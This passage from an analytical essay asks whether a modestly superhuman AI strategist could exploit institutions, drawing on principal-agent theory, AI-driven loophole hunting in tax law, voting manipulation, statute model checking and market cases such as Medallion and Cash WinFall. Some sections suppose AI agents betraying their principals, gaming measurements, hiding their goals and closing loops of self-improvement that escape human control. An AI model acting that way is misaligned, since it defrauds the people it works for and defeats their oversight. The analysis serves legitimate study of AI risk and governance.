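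The group's main disagreement is about what comes later. The group expects AI systems to take over AI research and improve themselves until they are far beyond people. In November 2026, Kokotajlo gave a more than 50% chance that AI systems would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while the researcher Ege Erdil gave about 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). If Kokotajlo is right, institutions may face modestly superhuman systems only briefly before much stronger ones arrive.

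In a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), members of the two camps found that they agreed more than they had expected. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that their "normal technology" view would have failed or stopped being useful if anyone developed and deployed such systems within the next decade. A modestly superhuman strategist would come close to meeting that definition, so their original essay offers less reassurance about such a system than a quick reading suggests.

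More recently, they have put less trust in institutions as they are. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they still think human and organisational change will determine the pace of its effects. In their view, institutions are an important source of stability but need "serious reforms" to keep serving that purpose, and society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks.

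Kapoor and colleagues criticise both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle. Their example is drug development, where AI may find new drugs quickly but clinical trials take years. The first group treats this delay as final and the second ignores it, while Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether testing can safely become faster. Delay can protect an institution, as when a slow approval process holds up a harmful drug, but it can also expose one, as when a slow legislature leaves a loophole open.

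Kapoor and colleagues also take self-improving AI seriously, although expert reviewers clearly rejected the research papers that AI agents produced in their first tests. In a note on Anthropic's automation figures, Narayanan predicted that people would keep the hard-to-specify work that falls between the tasks they hand to AI. He thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control, and that a fully closed loop of self-improvement could remove it.

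### What smarter agents can take

The economist Robin Hanson drew on research into principal-agent problems in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. A principal is someone who pays another person, the agent, to act for them. The agent often knows more than the principal and may use this to do less work or take more money. Economists also model regulation this way, with the government as the principal and a regulated company as the agent.

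The extra money an agent can earn in this way is called an agency rent. Suppose a company hires a consultant to help it meet an energy-saving target. Hard work costs the consultant $10,000 and raises the chance of meeting the target from 50% to 75%. The company can see whether the target is met but not how hard the consultant works, so it offers a bonus for success. The bonus has to be at least $40,000, because hard work raises the chance of earning it by only 25 percentage points. A hard-working consultant can then expect to earn $30,000 on average. Of this, $10,000 covers the effort and the other $20,000 is the agency rent. If the company could observe the work, it could pay for effort alone, and the rent would disappear.

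The consultant in this example already calculates perfectly, so a cleverer one would earn no more, which is Hanson's main point. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, and in their models those agents still earn only modest rents. Hanson knew of no finding that smarter agents cause more trouble, other things being equal. He gave the example of a twelve-year-old monarch choosing people to run the kingdom, and doubted that the child would be worse off, on average, with more capable ones.

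But the consultant could only work or not work. A cleverer consultant might find a way to rig the meter for $5,000. Rigging it would bring in $35,000 after costs, compared with $20,000 for honest work, and the company would pay a $40,000 bonus for nothing. A commenter in the debate suspected that economists' models leave out this possibility because they give agents unlimited rationality but very few possible actions. Someone looking for loopholes is looking for actions the rule-makers left off the list, and this may be where a better strategist has an advantage.

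Hanson listed several conditions that make agency problems worse, including hidden actions, noisy results, unusual agents and agents who can easily coordinate. Copies of one AI model might coordinate more easily than rival consultants, and a system that acts thousands of times a day is hard to watch. Competition among many similar systems would reduce agency problems, since a principal could replace one that asked for too much. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI*, Carlier and Davidson likewise argue that rents depend on private information, the complexity of the task and competition, and could rise if monitoring became harder.

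A principal also needs to know roughly what the agent wants. A fine deters a consultant who wants money. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares training an AI system to writing a contract that can't cover every case, so even the system's designers can't be sure what it is optimizing. A penalty may not deter a system whose goals nobody knows, although it can still deter the person or company that runs it.

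### The child monarchs

Stuart Armstrong's *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) takes up Hanson's example of the young monarch and gives real cases. Edward V of England lost his throne in 1483 to his "protector", who became Richard III and probably had him killed. The ten-year-old Athitayawong of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, had reigned for 36 days when his chief administrator deposed him. The Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor of China under house arrest. Guangxu is a weaker example because he was in his late twenties by then, though he had become emperor as a small child.

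Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents where institutions are strong and punish blatant abuse. In politics, agents have often betrayed their principals completely when they could get away with it. Hanson replied that a few such cases are hardly evidence that agency problems grow as agents get smarter. He added that some models pair perfectly rational agents with less rational principals and still do not produce huge extra rents. He conceded, however, that this research usually leaves out norms and laws.

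Hanson is right about the evidence, because Armstrong picked his cases from a list of rulers deposed as children, which leaves out every regent who handed over power on time. A commenter suggested comparing how often advisers deposed child rulers with how often they deposed adult ones. If the rates were similar, the gap in wisdom between ruler and adviser would probably not explain the depositions. Besides being cunning, each usurper already held a powerful position at court, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on power better than a theory based on intelligence.

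Another commenter thought the average was the wrong measure, because smarter agents might serve most principals better and still do more damage to the ones they betray. An agency that deals with a million honest AI systems and one dishonest one could lose more to the dishonest system than it gains from all the others.

Armstrong's criticism shows that using Hanson's argument to defend institutions would be circular. Rents stay small in the models because principals can enforce contracts and limit what agents do, but the dispute is about whether real institutions could do this to a better strategist. Armstrong claimed only that nobody could count on institutions to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents, not that they would fail to do so.

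Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds a similar assumption throughout governance theory, that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. This assumption would be less accurate for a modestly superhuman AI system but still roughly true. An auditor would still have to find the system's schemes, though, perhaps among several million honest tax returns.

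## The view that the cost of finding and closing loopholes decides

On a third view, how well institutions resist exploitation depends on costs, such as what a taxpayer spends to devise a scheme and what an auditor spends to find it. Institutions survive because exploiting them is expensive and because officials usually repair the rules before the losses grow too large. AI would endanger institutions if it lowered the exploiters' costs more than the officials', regardless of which side was cleverer.

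### Hacking the tax code

The security expert Bruce Schneier made this argument in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), an essay for Harvard's Belfer Center. He defines a hack as something that a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated, so using a loophole is a hack but breaking a rule is not. For example, someone in ice hockey worked out that a curved stick gave faster and more accurate shots. Curved sticks also made the game more dangerous, but no rule forbade them because nobody had thought of them.

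Schneier's main example is the tax code, which he compares to a computer program that takes in a year's financial information and produces a tax bill. Like any program, it has bugs, and some bugs are vulnerabilities, meaning that someone can profit from them. A drafting error in the US tax law of 2017 gave the families of dead soldiers surprise tax bills of $10,000 or more. This was only a bug, since nobody could use it to pay less. The law also created a vulnerability by capping the deduction for property taxes from 2018, and people noticed that they might escape the cap by paying their 2018 bill early.

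The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, ruled on early payment before the end of the year and disallowed most of it. Only Congress could correct the drafting error. It repealed the provision in December 2019, though Schneier mistakenly wrote in 2021 that the error was still there. The repeal came two years after the provision passed, even though nobody defended the mistake. A profitable loophole usually has defenders, who can spend some of the profit on lobbying.

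US tax statutes run to about 2,600 pages, and regulations and rulings bring the total to about 70,000. Tax lawyers and accountants already search them for loopholes. Schneier expects AI to change the speed, scale and scope of that search, and Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers*, an article about his later book, adds sophistication. Work that takes people months could take hours. One method could serve a huge number of users, as with DoNotPay, an automated service that had helped motorists overturn hundreds of thousands of parking tickets. AI systems also influence decisions about loans, bail and jobs, so hacks of those systems would damage more parts of life. A more sophisticated system would try combinations of rules too complicated for a person to keep in mind.

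Since only sophistication requires better strategy, Schneier's argument could be right even if AI systems never became modestly superhuman.

He thinks AI would find too many loopholes for officials to close. He warned in *Exploring a World of AI Hackers*, the Belfer Center's short summary of the essay, that hundreds of new loopholes in tax law or financial regulation would overwhelm the underlying systems. Suppose exploiters find 20 loopholes a year and officials can close 25. If AI lets exploiters find 100 a year and officials close 50, the number of open loopholes grows by 50 a year even though officials have doubled their output. These invented figures assume that every loophole needs its own patch, which is too pessimistic. A court that rejects the idea behind thirty similar schemes closes all thirty, and general anti-avoidance rules can have the same effect.

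Schneier expected ambiguity to protect institutions for a while, because the AI programs of 2021 needed formal rules and clear feedback. He thought they would hack finance first and would not yet put tax lawyers out of work. In the same essay he argues that loosely worded systems are easier to hack because they leave more room for interpretation. Both claims can be true, since a lawyer can exploit vague wording that a program limited to formal rules can't use. But today's language models can read legal prose and argue about it, so ambiguity now protects institutions much less. *AIs Hacking the Law* (Schneier, 2026) cites a German project that used language models to find previously unrecorded flaws in German law, though Schneier thought such work was still in its early stages.

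Schneier expects the defenders to win in the long run, because anyone could use the same tools to test a bill before the vote. The danger would come during the transition, when AI systems search old laws that nobody had tested. This optimism fits software better than tax. A software company normally wants to fix its bugs, but lobbyists put some tax loopholes into the law deliberately, sometimes with the sponsoring legislator's knowledge. Schneier concedes that publishing a vulnerability doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it.

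### Why there isn't more exploitation

Pollman (2019), in *Tech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and Limits*, examines the puzzle of why companies don't exploit more of the many gaps between laws, starting from the legal scholar Victor Fleischer's *Regulatory Arbitrage* (2010). In Fleischer's example, a company's owners could control it more easily if it incorporated in Delaware, but it would pay less tax in Bermuda. Bermuda is the better choice only if the tax saving exceeds the extra costs.

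Fleischer lists five constraints on regulatory arbitrage: legal, professional, ethical and political constraints, and transaction costs. The transaction costs include searching, bargaining, dealing with someone who knows more than you do, and making sure that partners keep their word. The last column of this table is a rough judgment of how AI would affect each cost.

| Cost | What the exploiter has to do | Likely effect of AI |
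|---|---|---|
| Search | Find a gap and check that it pays | Large fall |
| Bargaining | Draft contracts and agree terms | Large fall for drafting, smaller for agreement |
| Information | Learn what partners know and how officials will react | Some fall, but secrets stay secret |
| Agency | Stop staff and partners from cheating or talking | Could fall or rise |
| Legal | Get past courts and rules that look through a deal's form | Smaller fall |
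| Political | Keep the goodwill of officials | Little change |

AI could raise or lower agency costs. A system that does the work of twenty accountants leaves fewer people who might talk to a journalist, but its owner has to trust it, perhaps without knowing exactly what it is optimizing. Professional and ethical constraints seem less important, since Fleischer thought them "almost trivial" in practice.

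Cheaper advice matters most where each loophole saves its user little. Suppose a loophole would save a household $800 a year, but finding and using it takes $3,000 of professional advice. Households leave it alone, and the rule works. If AI cuts the price of the advice to $50 and a million households use the loophole, the government loses $800 million a year. A multinational that saves $50 million from a similar loophole would already have paid even $3 million for advice, so the lower price matters less to it. Many rules may work only because avoiding them costs more in lawyers' fees than it saves, and such rules could fail even if no AI system outwits the best human teams.

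Even if finding loopholes took no effort, exploiting them would still take work. Pollman describes how the music-sharing service Napster failed because its central control made it liable for copyright infringement. Its successor Gnutella avoided that liability by having almost no central control, but it was unstable and performed poorly. The founders of Kazaa brought back some hierarchy, and after a lawsuit in the Netherlands they sold the application to a company in Vanuatu, which had no copyright law. Finding such a country was probably easier than designing a service that avoided liability and still worked well. Legal services such as Apple's iTunes eventually overtook all three.

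Pollman adds public anger to Fleischer's list of constraints. The ride-hailing company Uber kept its costs down by classifying drivers as independent contractors. In 2017, after a series of scandals, London's transport authority refused to renew its licence, partly because of software that Uber had used elsewhere to evade enforcement. Uber won a shorter licence on appeal the next year, after accepting new oversight. New York capped the number of ride-hailing cars in 2018 and set a minimum wage that raised drivers' pay by about 23%. Pollman notes that public anger constrains a company only if the public can see what it is doing. People might never protest against an AI system that ran thousands of schemes too small and dull to attract attention.

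Competition among exploiters won't close a loophole either. When traders buy something cheaply in one market and sell it for more in another, their trades push the two prices together until the gap closes. Partnoy (2019), in *The Law of Two Prices*, argues that regulatory arbitrage has no such effect. If the law treats two equivalent transactions differently, the difference in regulatory cost keeps their prices apart no matter how many people exploit it. A tax loophole can therefore stay profitable even after it becomes widely known.

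### Elections that are hard to manipulate

Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied voting as a simple case of trying to protect an institution by making its exploits hard to find. In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite each proved that nearly every voting rule sometimes rewards a voter for lying about their preferences. The theorem covers rules that choose one winner from three or more candidates, don't use chance, and make it possible for any candidate to win. Among these rules, only those that let one voter dictate the result can't be manipulated.

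In a hypothetical election, five voters rank four candidates under the Borda count. Each ballot gives three points to the candidate ranked first, two to the second, one to the third and none to the last. Four of the voters rank the candidates, from first to last, ABCD, BCAD, CABD and DACB. The fifth voter's true ranking is BACD, and this voter knows how the others voted.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
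| Points from the other four ballots | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Total with the honest ballot B, A, C, D | 10 | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Total with the ballot B, C, D, A | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 |
| Total with the ballot B, D, C, A | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

If the voter ranks the candidates honestly, A wins. The obvious lie is to rank A last, but if C then moves up to second place, B and C tie. B wins outright only if the voter ranks D, their least favorite candidate, second.

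In *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election* (1989), John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that the voter can find a ballot that works, if there is one, without trying them all. The voter puts the favourite first, then fills each lower place in turn with any remaining candidate whose total would stay below the favourite's. If no candidate fits a place, no ballot will work. Here the favourite, B, has 9 points. Second place would take A to 10 and C to 9, so it goes to D. Third place would take A to 9, so it goes to C. With 20 candidates there are more than two billion billion possible ballots, but this method needs at most 190 checks.

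Bartholdi and colleagues also found a rule that defeats the shortcut. It scores candidates on their head-to-head contests and breaks ties by adding up the scores of the rivals each one beat, so a voter who moves a harmless candidate up may improve a dangerous candidate's tie-break. They proved that finding a successful lie under this rule is NP-complete, although counting the votes is still easy. NP-completeness roughly means that any method guaranteed to work in every election probably takes time that grows very quickly with the number of candidates.

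That apparent protection concerns only the hardest cases. Ehud Friedgut, Gil Kalai and Noam Nisan (2008) proved that in elections with three candidates and randomly chosen ballots, even a random lie has a meaningful chance of success unless the rule is close to a dictatorship or favours particular candidates. Toby Walsh (2010) tested the single transferable vote, another rule that is hard to manipulate in the worst case. In almost every election he tried, a program easily found a way for one voter to manipulate the result or proved that there was none.

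A tax code may contain some very hard puzzles too, but an exploiter can skip them and look for an easy one. The fifth voter also knew everyone else's ballot, which real voters don't. Secrecy therefore protects an election better than a difficult formula does, because a faster computer is little help without the data.

### Checking statutes like software

Programmers have tools called model checkers that search for such flaws systematically, and the Yale law professor Scott Shapiro expects people to use them on the law. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, Shapiro (2026) recalls the computer scientist Ruzica Piskac explaining these tools in a class they taught together on security, law and logic. Microsoft had used them to catch faulty device drivers, one cause of Windows' "Blue Screen of Death". The article claims that machines can find loopholes before lawyers do because machines take rules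 more seriously than the people who wrote them do.

A model checker needs a formal description of a system's possible states and the steps between them, along with a property that should always hold. For a device driver, the property might be that the driver never releases a lock it doesn't hold. The checker explores the states the system can reach and either confirms the property or produces a sequence of steps that breaks it.

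Suppose a law pays $10,000 a year to every company with fewer than 50 employees on 31 December, and the legislature wants no company with 50 or more employees to receive it. The permitted steps include hiring, forming a subsidiary and transferring staff. The checker would report that a company with 90 employees can form a subsidiary on 30 December, move 45 people into it, collect two grants and move them back in January. Any lawyer would see this at once, so the method would be more useful on a statute with hundreds of interacting provisions, where nobody could read through all the combinations.

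The checker considers only the steps that someone has listed, and "reasonable" is hard to translate into logic. Officials also need a precise statement of the law's purpose, and tax codes don't have one. An exploiter needs only to search for a lawful sequence of steps that brings the tax bill below a certain figure. Officials can run the same search, but they then have to decide which results are abuses.

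In a podcast interview for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Shapiro said more generally that tools for complying with the law also help people evade it. He considers this dual use inevitable, according to *Continuing Legal Education Written Materials*, training materials based on an interview with him. A company can use the same tool to ask what a rule requires and how to get the result it wants within the rule's wording. Banning the tools would therefore deprive honest users of cheap legal help.

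### Regulators against the regulated

Regulators have some advantages that no private firm can match. They help set the conditions for a successful legal challenge, and could send disputes over a dangerous technology to a specialist tribunal. They can forbid an activity to anyone without a licence, which leaves much less room for creative compliance than a list of prohibitions. A rich government can buy more computing power than most firms, and could reserve the newest models for itself for a few months. It can also test a draft rule in private for as long as it likes before anyone else sees it.

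AI might reduce the trade-off between rules and standards. If an official model could reliably predict how a court would apply "reasonable", firms could consult it before acting, and the standard would give them nearly as much certainty as a rule. But an exploiter could submit thousands of slightly different schemes to the same model until it predicted that a court would allow one.

Regulated firms can move faster than the government, because they can adopt new models sooner and legislatures are slow by design. If officials test a bill with the best model of early 2027 and the law takes effect three months later, firms may search it for loopholes with a better one. Standards work well for rare disputes, but a court will take years to hear a thousand plausible workarounds separately, and the conduct may continue meanwhile. Firms can also study the published law and rearrange their affairs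 in private. The profits from one successful workaround can pay for the lawyers and lobbyists who defend it.

Nvidia's sales of AI chips to China show regulators trying to close loopholes under this kind of pressure. In 2022 the United States limited how fast exported chips could exchange data, and Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall within the limit. The government tightened its rules in 2023, Nvidia designed the H20, and the government introduced a new licensing scheme in 2025. Officials responded each time, but human engineers kept the contest going for three years without superhuman strategy.

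In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) expects highly capable AI agents both to strengthen and to undermine legal institutions. Such agents could help officials gather information and enforce the law, but they would also sign contracts and go to court for their own purposes. In *The Offshore Origins of Regulatory Arbitrage*, Murray (2026) warns against treating all regulation as futile. He argues that a calculating attitude to compliance has spread from offshore finance to the core of the economy and has weakened society's ability to manage shared risks. Cheap AI advice could spread this attitude to people who now obey rules without working out whether doing so is to their advantage.

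The regulators' advantages mostly depend on decisions they have yet to make, such as creating the tribunal or buying the computing power, while firms get theirs by default. A government could probably make those preparations for a few high-stakes areas, such as nuclear materials or advanced AI, but it could hardly do so for all of its laws.

The slowest step also limits how much AI can help each side. Suppose exploiters need six months to find a loophole and three to set up companies and bank accounts, while officials need six months to draft a patch and eighteen to get it through the legislature. If AI made both the search and the drafting instantaneous, exploiters would need three months instead of nine, but officials would still need eighteen instead of twenty-four. An agency that can change the rule itself, as the IRS did over early property tax payments, avoids most of the wait. But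 an agency with that power could also change rules for everyone else with little debate.

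## How much a small advantage has earned in markets

A small advantage is easier to value in markets than in wars because traders' gains are measured in money. In four well-documented cases, people with a modest edge earned from about $1 million a year to several billion. The size of the edge explains little of this difference, which depended more on how much they could bet before their own bets used up the opportunity.

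### Medallion's many small bets

Renaissance Technologies, a New York firm founded by the mathematician James Simons, runs a hedge fund called Medallion. Its programs look for patterns in past prices that slightly predict short-term movements, then place thousands of bets at once that some prices will rise and others will fall. According to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), Robert Mercer, one of the firm's leaders, told a friend that the firm was right on 50.75% of its trades.

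If every trade were an even-money bet of one dollar, winning 50.75% of them would earn an average of 1.5 cents a bet. The chance of being ahead would be only about two in three after 1,000 bets, but 93% after 10,000, and after 100,000 a loss would be almost impossible. The average gain grows with the number of bets, n, while the typical swing from luck grows only with √n. Making four times as many bets therefore reduces the chance of a loss as much as doubling the edge does, provided that the bets are independent.

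Bradford Cornell, an emeritus professor of finance, studied the returns that Zuckerman published for Renaissance's Medallion fund. They averaged 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing year, according to Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims*. LeCompte's *Proof of Superior Investment Expertise?* gives Cornell's compound rate as 63.3% a year, against 39.8% for a hypothetical investor who timed the market perfectly. Medallion's investors kept less because Renaissance charged very high fees. Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020) put the return after costs at 35–40% a year.

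No fund could have earned 63.3% a year for 31 years while reinvesting all its profits. Medallion started with about $20 million, and at that rate it would have grown to about $80 trillion by the end of 2018, more than the value of all the world's listed shares. Renaissance instead paid out profits, removed outside investors and held the fund at around $10 billion. Zuckerman put its total trading profit over those years at just over $100 billion.

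Renaissance kept the fund small because large orders move prices. Suppose a signal predicts that a share will rise by 0.10%, and every $10 million of buying adds 0.01% to the average price the buyer pays. The most profitable order is $50 million, which earns $25,000. A $100 million order earns nothing. A signal that is 10% better, predicting a rise of 0.11%, earns at most $30,250, or 21% more.

If trading fees cost another 0.09%, the same improvement doubles the margin from 0.01% to 0.02% and quadruples the best possible profit, but only from $250 to $1,000. In this example, a slight edge multiplies profits most for a trader who was barely breaking even, though that trader still earns little.

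Renaissance also runs funds for outside investors, and these funds hold their positions for longer. Institutional Investor reported that Cornell found their returns "relatively mundane". This suggests that even Renaissance could not apply Medallion's edge to much larger sums, although the funds' different strategies make the comparison imperfect.

Prediction was only part of Medallion's success, though the fund is the standard example of superior prediction. The 7 Circles' *Renaissance*, a blog post, quotes Zuckerman's view that cheap borrowing, better data and a willingness to cap the fund's size all helped. By his account, Medallion could hold about $12.50 of investments for each dollar of its own, so a 66% return on its capital would be about 5% on its investments. Renaissance got some of this borrowing through contracts called basket options, under which a bank formally owned the shares.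 It also used them for regulatory arbitrage, reporting short-term gains as long-term ones, which the US taxes more lightly. In 2021 Simons and other Renaissance executives agreed to pay the IRS as much as $7 billion to settle the resulting dispute.

### The one-sided bet against the pound

In October 1990 Britain joined the Exchange Rate Mechanism, under which European governments limited how far their currencies could move against one another. Britain promised to keep the pound within 6% of 2.95 German marks, so the Bank of England had to buy pounds whenever the pound fell to about 2.78 marks. By September 1992 the promise was hard to believe, because Germany was keeping interest rates high to control inflation after reunification, while Britain was in recession and needed lower rates.

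A trader could borrow pounds, sell them for marks near the floor and buy them back later. If the floor held, the pound might recover by, say, 1%, and the trader would lose that much. If the pound broke through the floor, it might fall by 10%. On these figures, the bet was worth making if the chance of a collapse was above one in eleven. Raising interest rates was a weak defence, because even at 15% a year, borrowing pounds for a week cost only about 0.3%.

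George Soros's Quantum Fund sold about $10 billion worth of pounds. Stanley Druckenmiller, who managed the fund, had proposed the bet, and Soros urged him to make it much larger. On 16 September 1992, the British government raised its main interest rate from 10% to 12%, announced a rise to 15% for the next day and spent billions buying pounds. That evening it suspended Britain's membership of the European Exchange Rate Mechanism. Within a few weeks the pound had fallen to about 2.50 German marks, and Quantum had made about $1 billion.

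Papers the Treasury released in 2005 put its loss at £3.3 billion. Only about £800 million was a trading loss. The rest was mostly profit the Treasury would have made by keeping its foreign currency and letting the pound fall.

Many traders could see what Soros saw, but he stood out mainly for how much he was willing to bet. In an ordinary market, selling $10 billion of pounds would have pushed the price down before he had finished. But the Bank of England was buying at an almost fixed price, so a trader's gain rose in proportion to the stake. The opportunity lasted until the government withdrew its promise.

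Similar bets have failed. Traders who sold the French franc later that month lost money when the German central bank helped France defend it. In August 1998, traders in Hong Kong sold the local currency and local shares, expecting that defending the currency would raise interest rates and lower share prices. They did not expect the government to buy shares, but it spent about $15 billion doing so, and many of the traders lost heavily.

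### Cash WinFall

Massachusetts introduced a lottery game called Cash WinFall in 2004. Players paid $2 and picked six numbers out of 46. When the jackpot reached $2 million and nobody won it, the lottery "rolled down" the money, sharing it among players who had matched fewer numbers. In *How Not to Be Wrong* (2014), the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg lists the prizes for one such draw, on 7 February 2005.

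| Numbers matched | Chance | Ordinary prize | Prize on 7 February 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 39,028 | $4,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 801 | $150 | $2,385 |
| 3 | 1 in 47.4 | $5 | $60 |
| Average value of a ticket | | $0.40 | $5.53 |

The bottom row is the sum of each prize multiplied by the chance of winning it. This sum leaves out the jackpot, which was worth at most about 21 cents a ticket, and the free ticket for matching two numbers. The game was a bad bet on ordinary days, but on that day a $2 ticket was worth $5.53 on average.

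James Harvey, a student at MIT, noticed this in January 2005 while looking for a final-term project. He needed only a few days to work out that the game could be profitable, according to The Tech's *Inspector General's Report on 'MIT Group'* (2012). Three other betting syndicates discovered the same thing, including one that belonged to Gerald and Marjorie Selbee, a retired couple from Michigan. The Tech's *Massachusetts lottery woes* (2011) reported that they each spent $307,000 on tickets in three days in July 2011, and that Marjorie tied up a liquor store's ticket machine for hours at a time. With 300,000 tickets, a buyer could expect to match four numbers about 375 times, so luck mattered far less than it did for someone with one ticket.

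The syndicates couldn't expand for long, because they were competing for a fixed pot. Every ticket has the same chance of winning, so if a pot of J dollars rolls down over N tickets, each ticket is worth roughly $0.40 + J/N. If J is $2 million and ordinary players have bought 500,000 tickets, each ticket is worth about $4.40 before the syndicates buy any, and every ticket they buy lowers that value.

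| Tickets the syndicates buy | Value of each ticket | Syndicates' expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $3.73 | $173,000 |
| 300,000 | $2.90 | $269,000 |
| 600,000 | $2.21 | $128,000 |
| 800,000 | $1.93 | −$53,000 |

The syndicates spent about $40 million over seven years and won about $48 million, according to The Tech's *Lottery officials knew about Cash WinFall's flaws* (2012), which summarised a report by the state's inspector general. That is a 20% return, but a combined profit of only a little over $1 million a year, because they had few opportunities to use their large edge on each ticket.

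In August 2010, the MIT group created its own opportunity by buying about 700,000 tickets, which pushed the jackpot to $2 million before the lottery expected it. Gerald Selbee explained, in Stop Predatory Gambling's *Mass. Lottery Officials Helped High Rollers See Windfalls* (2012), that anyone with enough cash could do this quietly, and that other players would stay away because they wouldn't know a roll-down was coming. Selbee said he could have done it too, but his syndicate held back because he thought it unfair to other players, an ethical constraint of the kind Fleischer considered almost trivial.

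Lottery officials had known about the syndicates since 2005, but the state asked for a review only six years later, after the Boston Globe exposed the betting, according to ABC News' *Massachusetts Lottery Critics Say Game Cheated Public* (2012). Officials had waived the lottery's existing limit of $5,000 a day on each ticket machine for the shops that sold tickets to the syndicates. In its *Comment on Report by Office of the Inspector General*, the Massachusetts Office of the State Treasurer admits that the lottery was "well aware" of the betting and had been "passive". Once officials stopped granting waivers, halved the limit and suspended some of the shops' licences, the syndicates could no longer bet on the same scale.

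Officials had little reason to act sooner, because the state profited from every ticket. The inspector general found no illicit activity or collusion and concluded that no player had been disadvantaged, since everyone had the same odds. The odds were the same, but the syndicates' purchases reduced other players' prizes. In the example above, an ordinary player's ticket is worth $4.40 if the syndicates buy none and $2.90 if they buy 300,000.

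### Jane Street in India

Jane Street, a New York trading firm, made $4.3 billion in India in a little over two years. In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) temporarily barred it from the market and said it would seize 48.4 billion rupees ($570 million) in alleged unlawful gains, Fortune (2025) reported.

The case mainly concerns Bank Nifty, an index of 12 Indian bank shares. A call option on the index pays out if it ends above a set level, and a put option pays out if it ends below one. On the days when options expire, far more money rides on the options than on the shares that determine the index. On 17 January 2024, options turnover was 353 times turnover in the shares, after adjusting for the exposure that each option carried. SEBI's order, in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), describes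 Jane Street's trades that day:

1. From 9:15 to 11:47 in the morning, Jane Street bought bank shares and futures worth about $525 million. It accounted for 15–25% of trading in most of them, which supported the index.
2. In the same period it bought puts, which the higher index had made cheap, and sold calls, which it had made expensive. These positions amounted to a bet of about $3.9 billion that the index would fall.
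3. From 11:49 until the market closed, it sold nearly all the shares and futures, which pushed the index down and made the options pay.

Jane Street lost about $7 million on the shares and futures and made about $88 million on the options. SEBI alleges the same pattern on 14 other days. It also alleges that the firm traded heavily near the close on six more days to move the final index value.

Jane Street denies manipulating the market. In July 2025 it told its staff that the trades were "basic index arbitrage", which means buying in one market and selling in another when their prices are out of line. It has also argued that reviews by the exchange and the regulator found no evidence of manipulation (Kochuveedan, 2026, *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation*).

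SEBI's best evidence is that Jane Street's bet on a fall was 7.3 times the size of its purchases of shares and futures, when the two sides of an arbitrage should roughly match. Its estimate of how far Jane Street moved prices is much weaker. SEBI added up every small rise and fall in price that came with one of the firm's trades. By that count, Jane Street's buying added 1,653 rupees to the price of ICICI Bank, a share that cost about 990 rupees, while everyone else's trades took off 1,659. The same method would produce a huge figure for any persistent, aggressive buyer. SEBI also drew nearly all its sample from the firm's 30 most profitable days in Bank Nifty options, when its bets were bound to look well timed.

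SEBI lifted the ban after Jane Street paid the disputed sum into an escrow account, and the firm appealed to the Securities Appellate Tribunal. Jane Street wants detailed order records for its defence, and SEBI has called the amount requested "absurd", according to VCCircle's *Jane Street trying to delay probe, seeking 'absurd' amount of data* (2026). Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026) reported that on 21 October 2026 the tribunal reserved its decision on that request. SEBI said it was still investigating, and more than a year after the ban nobody had ruled on whether the trades were lawful.

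The disputed $570 million is about 13% of what Jane Street earned in India. The firm probably earned much of the rest by being better informed than the people it traded against. SEBI found in 2024 that 93% of individuals who traded futures and options had lost money over three years. A skilled firm could win billions from these traders without manipulating the market.

If SEBI has described the method correctly, it depends on a small market setting the payouts in a much larger one. Anyone with enough capital could copy it. In September 2026, SEBI acted against two Indian firms over a similar alleged pattern in smaller, less heavily traded shares, according to The New Indian Express's *SEBI cracks down on two 'desi' Jane Street for F&O manipulation* (2026).

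### Why some profit remains

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz showed in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) why competition can't eliminate all such profits. If prices already reflected all the information anyone could gather, nobody would pay to gather it, and then prices would have no way of reflecting it.

In their model, traders can pay a cost, c, for information, θ, about what an asset will pay, u. Those who don't pay can still learn something from the price, P. Traders buy the information until doing so is no better than relying on the price:

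e^(ac) = √(Var(u | P) / Var(u | θ))

Here a is the traders' aversion to risk. Var(u | P) measures the uncertainty of a trader who knows only the price, and Var(u | θ) measures the uncertainty of a trader who has bought the information. If the price fully revealed that information, the two would be equal and the right-hand side would be 1. But the left-hand side is above 1 whenever the information costs anything, so prices have to stay inaccurate enough to repay the traders who buy it.

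Competition keeps informed traders from getting rich. Suppose mispricing in some market is worth $50 million a year and the research needed to find it costs each firm $1 million a year. Firms enter until 50 of them share the money and each just covers its costs. A new firm that could do the same research for $900,000 would profit by only about $80,000 a year. But if it could always trade just before the other 50, it could take most of the $50 million.

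In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Matteo Aquilina, Eric Budish and Peter O'Neill studied races in which traders compete to make the same trade first. They used London Stock Exchange records that included failed attempts to trade, which showed who lost each race as well as who won. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second, and six firms won more than 80% of them. A trader who is slightly faster can win the whole prize in a race, many times a day. The average prize was only a few pounds, but they estimated the total for the world's stock markets at about $5 billion a year.

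### Why correct bets can fail

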